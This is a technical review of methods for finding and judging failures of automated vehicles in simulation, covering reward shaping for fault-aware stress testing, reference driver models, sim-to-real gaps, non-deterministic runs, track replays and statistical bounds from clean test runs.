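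The proof holds only under the model's assumptions, which allow only mild braking. The car ahead never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², so the tests don't cover an emergency stop. The ego vehicle may brake only up to a comfort limit of about 2.9 m/s², although the model's physical limit is about 7.9 m/s². The method would therefore exclude some states that may be safe for a vehicle that brakes hard. Computing the set also requires equations for the traffic. The researchers had these for one car following another, but nobody has them for a busy junction.

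### Rewarding improper behaviour

Adaptive stress testing (AST) also tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST often finds a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and that it keeps finding the same failure. They tested a separate change to the reward for each problem.

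The search uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to find crashes for which the ego vehicle is to blame. RSS defines a safe distance and the proper response to a dangerous situation, such as braking at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again. A program can therefore label the vehicle's behavior at each time step of a run as proper or improper. Let f be the share of steps in which the ego vehicle behaved improperly. A collision now counts as a failure only if f exceeds a threshold, so a crash in which the ego vehicle always behaved properly does not count.

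The researchers trained AST with and without this change on Koren and colleagues' crosswalk scenario, with one pedestrian, and drew 1,000 runs from each version. Without the change, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With it, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all when the pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

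(The printed reward contains a puzzle. If a run ends without a qualifying failure, the penalty grows with f, which would steer the search away from improper driving. The researchers' reasoning, that runs with more improper steps are closer to a collision, calls for the opposite sign.)

However, improper behaviour doesn't always mean that a crash was avoidable. In the cut-in at 15 metres, a vehicle that brakes late behaves improperly, but it would have crashed even if it had braked on time. In one of AST's ordinary runs, by contrast, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. RSS classifies the car's response as proper because the danger came from the side and the car didn't move sideways, but a careful driver might have stopped before the crosswalk. The labels also depend on the assumed limits, which here include a response time of zero because the simulated car has no built-in delay.

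To stop AST from repeating itself, Corso and colleagues add a bonus for failures that differ from earlier ones. They divide each path into n segments, take the average position c of each, and define the difference between two paths as

D = (1/n) Σ ‖c¹ᵢ − c²ᵢ‖.

The reward for a new failure is proportional to its average difference from the best failures found so far. The test had two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk, and AST returned 25 failures with each reward.

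| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian causes the encounter | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Although the bonus contains no information about fault, it led AST to ten failures that point to weaknesses in the driving policy. Once AST had used up the easy way to cause a failure, it had to find others. The remaining 15 failures revealed no such weaknesses. Combining the bonus with the RSS reward would be the obvious way to remove them, but the researchers left that for later work.

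### Keeping an escape open at every step

A scenario can start in a safe state, but if the other car has enough freedom, even a good driver may be unable to avoid failure a second later. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this repeatedly as the scenario unfolds.

Their check uses the *largest feasible region*, the set of states from which the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision. The idea comes from reachability analysis, which studies what states a system can get to. Let h(s) be −1 if the vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 otherwise. The value of a state is

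V(s) = min over ego policies of the highest h in the rest of the run.

If V(s) is zero or less, some way of driving keeps the vehicles apart; otherwise, contact is unavoidable.

At each step, the program moves the attacking car as follows:

1. A traffic model trained on recorded driving ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning by how likely a driver is to choose them.
2. The program keeps the 20 most likely.
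3. It predicts the state that each would lead to and looks up V.
4. Among the moves that leave the ego vehicle an escape, it picks the one that brings the cars closest together.
5. If no move leaves an escape, it picks the one with the lowest V.

V can't be computed exactly for real traffic, so a neural network was trained to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions. Scenarios generated from 1,000 recorded Waymo scenes were then evaluated twice. In the first evaluation, the ego vehicle followed its recorded path without reacting, which tested whether the attack was dangerous. In the second, a learned planner drove, which tested whether the vehicle could escape.

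| Method | Collisions when the ego vehicle doesn't react | Scenarios the planner solves |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| ADV-BMT, a rival generator | 91.5% | 32.4% |

Removing the feasible region made the attacks slightly more effective and left far more of them unsolved. The results also depend on the limit of 20 moves. With only the 10 most likely moves, the attacking car caused a collision in 20.3% of scenes, which suggests that very ordinary driving rarely produces a dangerous attack.

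Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but their test can't show this. A planner's escape shows that the collision was avoidable, but a crash can mean either that no escape existed or that the planner missed one, which is the kind of failure a tester is looking for. The 13.5% of SaFeR's scenarios that the planner failed to solve may include both cases. The network also learned which states are escapable partly from data in which the same planner drove, so the region of escapable states it learned may partly reflect what this planner can do.

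This guarantee is weaker than the controlled invariant set's. Chou and colleagues require a safe control for every permitted disturbance, whereas V is computed for the best ego policy without assuming the worst future behaviour by the attacker. The repeated checks partly compensate, but they rely on the network's estimates.

### Scoring the scenario after the best response

Another option is the two-player version of the search, which lets the ego vehicle respond as well as it can and scores the remaining margin. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) uses this version to look for vehicles that the ego vehicle can't see, such as one behind a parked lorry.

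A hidden vehicle has to be consistent with what the ego vehicle has already observed. The program generates possible positions in the blind area, with a speed and heading for each, and traces them backwards in time. It discards a candidate if every backward path crosses ground the ego vehicle had observed to be empty. Across eight scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, checking 20 past frames instead of one reduced the average number of possible hidden vehicles from 3,392 to 2,777.

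The search then runs in rounds:

1. It generates legal paths for hidden vehicles that collide with the ego vehicle's current plan.
2. For each path, it looks for the ego response with the highest score.
3. It selects the hidden vehicle that leaves the ego vehicle with the lowest score.
4. If this score is lower than in the previous round, the best response becomes the new plan and the search repeats.

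A response scores minus infinity if it ends in contact. Other responses start at 100 and lose points for lost progress, leaving the route, harsh driving and passing too close.

In six of the eight scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that collided with the original plan, but the ego vehicle could avoid each collision by replanning and losing some progress or comfort. The final scores ranged from 84.71 to 96.26, with a mean of 91.24. A search that stopped at the first collision would have reported all six scenes as crashes. In the other two scenes, the search found no colliding vehicle within its budget. This doesn't prove that none exists, and Tan and colleagues don't guarantee that their heuristic search finds the worst one.

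This study defines "avoidable" generously. The program knows the hidden car's full path when it optimises each response, so the ego vehicle can start avoiding the car before it comes into view. A real driver would have less time to react. Delaying the ego vehicle's response, as Zeng and colleagues do, might turn some of the six into crashes.

Even if the tester scores each scenario after the best response, the search would still select unavoidable collisions first, because a hidden vehicle that nobody can escape scores minus infinity, the lowest possible value. The method labels such a case as unresolved, so the tester can set it aside. To find faults in the driving software, the tester also has to run it in the avoidable cases and compare its response with the best one. Tan and colleagues tested plans, not a driving system, so their six collisions aren't failures of any particular vehicle.

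### Reference drivers as a standard

All these methods test whether some controller could have avoided the failure. This is a demanding standard, because a computer that brakes perfectly within a tenth of a second can avoid crashes that no person could. Regulators have usually asked only that an automated vehicle do at least as well as a good human driver.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, has an annex that describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. The tester simulates one of them in a traffic conflict such as a cut-in. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the conflict counts as preventable and the automated vehicle should avoid a crash too. If the simulated driver crashes, the automated vehicle can only be expected to reduce the severity.

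This works only if the model resembles a competent driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving, all involving cut-ins. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three cases. A vehicle judged against that model would be excused for three crashes that ordinary drivers had avoided. The sample favours the human drivers, though, because it excludes those who crashed in similar situations.

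Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed its own reference models. The earlier one, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, and focuses on when that driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo introduced the Reference Driver, or ReD, which also models whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both (Waymo, 2026). Waymo and Delft University of Technology did the research behind ReD together and published it in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026).

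Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep surprise low. At each time step, the simulated driver:

1. estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large it looks and how fast its image grows, missing any growth below a threshold;
2. predicts a range of paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic norms;
3. works out how badly the current plan is likely to turn out, and adds this to a running total of surprise;
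4. compares a limited number of new plans once the total reaches a threshold, and otherwise continues with the old one;
5. takes the next action, allowing 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

The driver picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. This quantity rises with the risk of collision, harsh control, leaving the lane, losing speed and small safety margins, and falls if the plan would yield useful information.

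The model therefore computes the reaction time instead of using one set by the tester. In one simulation both cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to reach the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third kind of conflict, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction.

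### How the choice of reference changes the verdict

In the cut-in at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the ego vehicle crashes at every gap below 53.3 metres. The share of those crashes that count against it depends on which driver it is compared with.

| Reference driver | Avoids a crash from | Avoidable failures of the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 1.2 s, brakes at 7 m/s² | 52.6 m | Gaps from 52.6 to 53.3 m |
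| Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 35 m | Gaps from 35 to 53.3 m |
| Reacts in 0.5 s, swerves 2 m at 5 m/s² into an empty lane | 27.9 m | Gaps from 27.9 to 53.3 m |

Compared with the slowest reference, the ego vehicle looks almost blameless. Compared with a quick driver who can swerve, it has a serious fault.

The published model shows the same sensitivity. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Schumann and colleagues report that the simulated driver collides in 82.3% of runs when an oncoming car drifts across at a medium angle. When the driver can compare ten times as many plans in the same traffic, it collides in 51.6% of runs, so it avoids the crash almost three times as often. Because this reference driver succeeds in some runs and fails in others, a regulator would have to decide how often it must succeed before a crash counts as avoidable.

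The model's high collision rate is consistent with how people behave, since most participants in the driving simulator study it reproduces also crashed in that conflict. But Waymo describes ReD as a model of a careful and competent driver, and tuning it to human data supports describing it only as a model of typical drivers. No simulator study can settle whether society should accept a crash because most people would also have crashed.

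Waymo also has a stake in ReD's verdicts, since it uses ReD to assess its own vehicles. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can at least check how the verdicts change with the settings.

### Getting into a situation with no way out

Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on when the reference driver takes over. Suppose the ego vehicle is passing a slow queue in the next lane at 30 m/s when a car doing 10 m/s pulls out 30 metres ahead. A reference driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a 35-metre gap to slow to the car's speed, so taking over at that moment is too late to avoid the crash.

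If the same driver takes over four seconds earlier, gentle braking at 2 m/s² is enough to slow to 22 m/s. If the car still pulls out 30 metres ahead, the closing speed is 12 m/s and the driver needs 15 metres to avoid hitting it. The crash was therefore avoidable, and the ego vehicle shares responsibility for it even though its emergency braking may have been faultless.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes *conflict avoidance*, which is staying out of dangerous situations, from *collision avoidance*, which is escaping from one that has already begun. The study measures collision avoidance, as does the company's Collision Avoidance Testing, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe as covering conflicts that other road users start and that demand an urgent response. A vehicle could do well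 in such tests and still get into more conflicts than a careful person would.

Rules about ordinary driving can cover part of the gap. Regulation 157, for example, sets a minimum following distance that grows with speed and reaches 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. A vehicle that follows more closely has broken a rule before anything goes wrong, and a tester can score that with a separate margin. But there is no such rule for how fast to pass a slow queue.

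If the reference driver takes over earlier and knows what is coming, it can avoid nearly any crash by slowing down in time, so it must act only on what a driver could have seen. It must also trust other people to a reasonable degree. Schumann and colleagues favour lawful paths in their predictions because the simulated driver would otherwise expect any car in the next lane to swerve into it, and would keep taking needless evasive action. This trust also contributes to the crashes with the oncoming car, because the simulated driver expects that car to return to its own lane. A less trusting reference driver would avoid more crashes but would be a poor model of normal driving.

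Waymo says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. The paper's three scenarios all test responses to a conflict that another vehicle starts, so they are weaker evidence that ReD can represent such a driver than that it can represent emergency braking and swerving.

A tester can replay each failure with the reference driver taking over at different times. If a takeover at the moment of the cut-in prevents the crash, the fault is probably in the vehicle's emergency response. If the driver has to take over four seconds earlier to prevent it, the developers should look at how the vehicle chose its speed.

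## Do failures found in simulation occur on the road?

In the cut-in at 12 metres, with a closing speed of 8 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle had a margin of 0.67 metres. Suppose the simulator makes the road slightly too slippery, so the simulated car brakes at only 5 m/s². It then needs 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres to match speeds instead of 5.33, and the margin falls to 0.67 − 1.07 = −0.4 metres. The search reports a failure, even though the real car would have kept the required distance.

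Simulator errors affect a search for low margins more than they affect most other simulated tests. Suppose 1,000 scenarios all have a true margin of 1 metre, and the simulator adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4 metres. A tester who runs ten scenarios chosen at random has a 94% chance of seeing no failure. A search that finds the lowest margin among all 1,000 will typically find one of about −0.3 metres, which is a failure. This happens because the search picks the scenario with the most negative error, typically about −1.3 metres, even though the average error is zero.

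A simulator can also make a scenario look safer than it is. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, review 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. They distinguish *false alarms*, which are simulated failures that don't occur in reality, from *false confidence*, which results when a simulator misses real failures. A worst-case search puts false alarms at the top of its list, where an engineer can check them. But it moves away from real failures that the simulator scores as safe, so these stay among the passing scenarios.

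### Where the errors come from

Errors in simulated vehicle dynamics matter most near the limits of grip. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a car spins to face the other way. The simulated car turned at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at up to 40. The simulation also produced forces of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Stunts are extreme, but Kou's searches for rollovers also pushed the car to its limits, so their results depend heavily on how well the simulator models tyres in those conditions.

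A driving system that uses cameras or lidar also responds to errors in the simulated sensor data. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to differences in image appearance, road markings and the shapes of vehicles and people. A neural network can respond differently to two images that look alike to a person, so comparing them by eye isn't enough. Some testers avoid the problem by giving the planner the exact position of every object, but then the search can't find failures that begin with a missed detection. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), driving policies trained in the CARLA simulator had to rely on a noisier overhead view computed from one camera. The most successful policy completed only 8 of 30 runs, and another collided in 12 of 30.

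The simulated behavior of other road users is another source of error. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators usually move other vehicles by simple rules or replay their recorded paths. A replayed car can't react, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the vehicle in the recording did, the car behind may hit it. A search for collisions will soon find many crashes of this type.

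Even if the simulator models the world perfectly, the software may run on a faster or slower computer in simulation than in the car. In the cut-in, an extra delay of a tenth of a second reduces the margin by 0.8 metres, which is more than the true margin. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing delays as a separate source of error, alongside physics and sensing.

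### Runs that differ when repeated

The same scenario can also give a different margin on each run. Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied Autonomoose, a research driving system, at a junction where another car ignores a stop sign. They varied the other car's starting position over a range where they expected collisions, and ran each position 30 times. The smallest distance between the cars varied by up to several metres, and no position led to a collision every time. Parts of the system exchange messages without waiting for one another, so the timing differs between runs.

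A search selects runs that scored well by chance for the same reason that it selects simulator errors. Repeating every scenario and averaging the margins would reduce the effect of chance, but running 1,000 scenarios five times each would take roughly 80 to 160 hours. If the number of runs is fixed, repeating scenarios means trying fewer of them. With 500 runs, Klikovits and Arcaini could complete 50 rounds of their genetic algorithm without repetition, but only 10 with five runs per scenario.

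One proposed correction is to average each new result with those of similar scenarios the search has already run, which requires no extra simulation. The uncorrected search appeared to find the best scenarios, but its advantage almost always disappeared over 30 runs of the chosen scenarios. Averaging over 50 similar scenarios led to better results than five repeats in both scenario spaces tested, but not with a larger population. The method relies on similar scenarios having similar margins. In the cut-in with two braking levels, it would average the failures just above 14 metres with the passes just below, which could hide the failures.

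*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that several common simulators are significantly non-deterministic, even though developers rely on them for repeatable tests. It lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found unstable verdicts, which change between repeated runs, in only 1% to 5% of test cases, depending on the definition of failure. That share depends on which scenarios the tester runs. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a scenario with an average margin of 5 metres will almost never fail, while one with an average margin of 0.2 metres will fail in about a third of runs. A search concentrates on low margins, so its results will include many more unstable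 verdicts than a random sample.

### Comparing simulators

Repeating a run doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. The slippery road in the first example gives a margin of −0.4 metres however often the tester repeats the cut-in. A second simulator, built by other people, may not have the same fault.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two. Their search program runs each scenario in two simulators and looks for scenarios that score badly in both, with similar scores.

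On average, 70% of the failures found by a search that used more than one simulator occurred in all three simulators, compared with 47% for a search that used only one. More than half of the failures from the single-simulator search therefore depended on the choice of simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators reflects a real defect. But simulators that share a simplification, such as a perfectly flat road, can all produce the same wrong result. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real if that simulator is the most accurate in the relevant respect. Confirming or ruling out either possibility requires a physical test.

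### Replaying scenarios on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, replayed simulated scenarios with a real car. They ran Apollo 3.5, the software version that AV-Fuzzer tested, on a Lincoln MKZ and built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search could vary when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

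The car broke this constraint in 2% of 1,294 simulated runs. The researchers chose two failures, three marginal passes and two clear passes, and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Simulated result | Simulated margin | Margins on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | −0.27 m | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 m |
| Failure 2 | −0.59 m | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 m |
| Marginal pass 1 | 1.55 m | 4.70, 5.39 m |
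| Marginal pass 2 | 2.28 m | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 m |
| Marginal pass 3 | 3.35 m | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 m |
| Clear pass 1 | 2.95 m | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 m |
| Clear pass 2 | 3.45 m | 3.86, 6.50 m |

Of the eight track runs of simulated failures, five (62.5%) broke the constraint, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The eight runs of simulated failures come from only two scenarios, and even if they were independent, with so few runs the true share of failures could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

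The simulated margins poorly predicted which passes were close to failing on the track. Marginal pass 1 had the lowest simulated margin of the five but left plenty of room on the track. The only pass that failed on the track had the second-highest simulated margin.

The 93.3% is also a poor guide to how many real failures the simulation would miss. If 2% of scenarios fail in simulation and 62.5% of those fail on the track, the search can find real failures in 1.25% of all scenarios. If one in 100 of the simulated passes also failed on the track, those missed failures would make up another 0.98% of all scenarios, or 44% of the real failures. In the track tests, one in 15 simulated passes failed, although ten of those 15 runs used marginal scenarios that the researchers had picked for being close to simulated failures.

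Some of the differences arose because the dummy's platform had no automatic trigger, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. To separate this imprecision from simulator error, Fremont and colleagues simulated the timings recorded in four track runs, five times each. They measured the largest deviation between two paths in space or time, counting one metre or one second as 1. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11, and from one another by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope. They conclude that their simulation is accurate enough to suggest useful track tests but not to guarantee how the real car will behave.

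The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between repeats came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. This is a reason not to discard unstable scenarios automatically, because if the driving software causes the variation, the real car may behave just as inconsistently.

### Newer comparisons and learned simulators

Replays like these take a lot of labour. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the track and another half day to do around 25 runs. Much of the later research measures something other than whether the simulated and physical runs had the same verdict. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and three measured all four. They call for public collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report every combination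 of pass and failure.

*Sim2Real-AD* reports that its driving policies ranked in the same order on a full-size vehicle as in simulation, although they performed worse on the vehicle. According to the racing review, the ranking can change on the real car. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between two versions of the software, but it doesn't show whether a particular failure would occur on the road.

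*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in CARLA, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so errors that affect both routes equally cancel out in the comparison. The paper doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to the road.

Some newer simulators replace hand-written equations with a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, given the vehicle's latest action. It may generate the movements of other road users, the camera and lidar data, or both. Learning these from real driving could reduce the errors in traffic behaviour and sensor images.

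Each recording shows only what happened after the action the recorded vehicle took. If the ego vehicle brakes where that vehicle kept going, the model has to predict how others would have reacted, and the tester has no recording to compare with the prediction. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore warn that a close match to recordings doesn't validate a learned simulator once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. They suggest using data the model wasn't trained on to check new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

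Worst-case search is particularly hard for a world model because it looks for rare situations, and the training data contain few of them. Errors can also build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next, and a five-second scenario at ten predictions a second requires 50 in a row. If a pedestrian vanishes from the generated images for a few frames, the resulting crash could look like a fault in the car's perception.

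### How testers assess a simulator

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another, so assessors must judge it against a specific claim. UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator outside the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, combines approval of the simulation model with physical checks. It lets some virtual tests assume perfect perception, so those tests provide no evidence of how well the car detects its surroundings. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria, according to Emirates 24/7's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*.

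Until recently, there was no internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulation could be trusted. On 5 November 2026, Highways News reported in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had released ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to judge whether a simulator is fit for testing automated vehicles. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.

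The specification covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A manufacturer can include the result in its evidence for approval under the UN regulation, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements. A policy lead at Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the specification, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

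A simulator that matches measurements of ordinary braking very well may still be wrong about the violent swerve that a worst-case search selects. Testers therefore need to compare the simulator with physical tests that closely resemble the failures found. Changes to the simulator or the driving software can also make old comparisons unreliable, so testers may have to repeat some of them.

Physical runs can also correct an estimate from simulation. Suppose the tester simulates many random scenarios and replays n of them on a track. The average real margin can be estimated as

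R̄ₙ + c(S̄ − S̄ₙ),

where R̄ₙ is the average margin on the track, S̄ₙ is the average simulated margin for the same n scenarios, S̄ is the average over all the simulated scenarios, and c is a constant. If the replayed scenarios happened to be easier than average in simulation, the second term lowers the estimate. With a correlation of 0.8 between simulated and real margins and the best choice of c, 25 track runs are about as informative as 69 without the correction. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val that uses this technique, known as control variates. In this form it requires a random sample, not the output of a search.

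### Confirmed, unconfirmed and missed failures

A confirmed failure shows that the real vehicle can break the constraint, and the developers can then look for the cause. In Fremont and colleagues' six unsafe track runs, the likely causes were four planning errors, one wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A confirmed failure is also evidence that the simulator is useful in that part of the scenario space, so similar failures deserve more attention. Confirming a failure doesn't show how often it would happen in traffic or whether a good driver would have avoided it.

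A simulated failure that doesn't recur on the track may be a simulator error, but a few safe runs don't prove this. Failure 1 broke the constraint in two of four runs. If it fails half the time, a team that replays it only twice has a one-in-four chance of seeing two safe runs and dismissing a real problem. The team can rerun the simulation from the starting conditions measured on the track. If the simulated car still fails where the real one repeatedly doesn't, the model needs correcting, or the next search will probably find the same false failure.

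The simulated margin gives some indication of how many failures will be confirmed. Suppose true margins follow a normal distribution with an average of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 2, and the simulator's independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. For a simulated margin s, the expected true margin is then

5 + 0.8(s − 5),

where 0.8 is 2²/(2² + 1²). A simulated margin of −1 metre corresponds to an expected true margin of 0.2 metres, and only about 41% of such scenarios really fail. At −3 metres, about 94% do. A tester with little track time can therefore expect more confirmations from the deepest failures, as long as the simulator isn't badly wrong in a way that these figures leave out, as it was for the J-turn.

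A missed failure is the most serious result for safety, and more simulation with the same model won't necessarily expose it. The third marginal pass had a simulated margin of 3.35 metres, so a search for low margins would be unlikely to report it. Testers can find such cases by replaying some of the simulated passes on the track, as well as the failures. They can also treat every simulated margin below some positive limit as a possible failure, but this produces more false alarms. A limit just above 3.35 metres would have caught this case, but it would have flagged four of the five simulated passes, three of which never broke the constraint on the track.

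## What follows when the search finds no failure?

After enough repairs, a search may use up its budget without finding a negative margin. The tester then knows only that every scenario tried passed, and how close the worst of them came to failing. If the worst case found has a margin of 0.67 metres, the true minimum over the scenario space is at most that, but it could be far lower. Someone deciding whether the vehicle is safe needs a lower bound on that minimum.

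The 0.67 metres comes from the cut-in with two braking levels, in which the ego vehicle brakes hard if the starting gap is under 14 metres and gently otherwise. A search stuck in the local minimum at 12 metres misses the collision at 14 metres, and repeating the search from the same starting point gives the same result.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran two search programs against a simulated autopilot that knows the exact shape of the track. Both programs changed the car's starting position, heading and speed, and each ran nine times with a basic budget of up to 400 simulations. The simpler program found no failures, but the other, GenBo, found an average of 1.33 starting points per run from which the autopilot left its lane. The simpler program's results alone would therefore not have shown that the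 autopilot could fail.

The value of an empty result depends on how likely the search is to find a fault if there is one. Suppose the tester thinks there is an even chance that the software has a certain kind of fault. If the search finds such faults 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to 9%. If it finds them only 30% of the time, as ATheNA did with one requirement for the line of five cars, the chance falls only to 41%.

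Testers can estimate this detection rate by planting known faults in a copy of the software, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. They can also repeat the search from new random starting points. At a detection rate of 30%, ten independent searches would all miss the fault about 3% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the method has a blind spot. ForeSee had one for a requirement that random sampling violated after about 12 runs.

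### What 3,000 random runs show

Random testing is often slower at finding failures, but an empty result from it has a precise meaning. If a share p of scenarios fail, N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the vehicle's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were that high or higher, 3,000 runs without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time.

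The limit that clean runs place on the failure rate depends on the formula used. Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the probability of error at no more than 2e^(−2Np²). With 3,000 clean runs, this bound limits the failure rate only to 2.5%, and reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 1.8 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it is much looser than the exact calculation when failures are rare. Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each run. If all rates are equally likely at the start, 3,000 clean runs give almost the same limit as the exact formula. A more optimistic starting belief gives a lower limit, but only for people who share that belief.

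All of this assumes that the tester draws the scenarios independently, from a distribution that matches real traffic, and doesn't change the software during the test. Even then, 1 in 1,000 may be far too high. A car that meets ten cut-ins a day could fail once every 100 days. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) puts the reliability required of such critical systems at around one failure in 100 million hours. By the same formula, showing this would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one car. The paper also cites Kalra and Paddock's estimate that demonstrating an automated vehicle's safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles of driving.

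The bound doesn't apply to guided runs. Suppose 1% of real cut-ins begin at gaps between 14 and 16 metres, where the vehicle with two braking levels fails. A random sample of 3,000 cut-ins would almost certainly include at least one failure. But if a guided search gets stuck near 12 metres, the vehicle can pass all 3,000 runs, and a tester who applied the formula would report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100. Guided runs are neither independent nor representative of traffic, and they lack the weights that importance sampling would use to correct for this.

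### Covering the space between the tests

A tester who knows how quickly the margin can change can draw conclusions about scenarios nobody has run. Suppose a change of one metre in the starting gap never changes the margin by more than L metres, and the tester tries gaps at a spacing of h metres. Every untested gap then lies within h/2 of a tested one, so no margin can be lower than

lowest tested margin − Lh/2.

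With several parameters, the tester subtracts an Lh/2 for each.

In the first cut-in example, the margin was d − 0.5v − v²/8 − 2. It changes by 1 metre for each metre of gap d and, at closing speeds v up to 4 m/s, by at most 1.5 metres for each m/s. Testing gaps from 12 to 40 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 4 m/s, both in steps of one, takes 145 runs, and the lowest margin is 6 metres. Any untested scenario in these ranges is within half a step of a tested one in both gap and speed, so its margin can be lower by at most 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 metres. No cut-in in this space can therefore have a margin below 4.75 metres.

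This method becomes impractical as parameters are added. Testing ten values for each of eight parameters requires 100 million runs, which take about 32 years at 10 seconds each. A thousand computers could finish in 12 days, but two more parameters would raise that to more than three years. Ten values per parameter also make a coarse grid. Ten evenly spaced gaps from 12 to 40 metres are 3.1 metres apart, so the allowance is 1.6 metres when L is 1. If all eight parameters need the same allowance, the total is 12.4 metres, and the grid rules out a failure only if every tested scenario passes by more than that.

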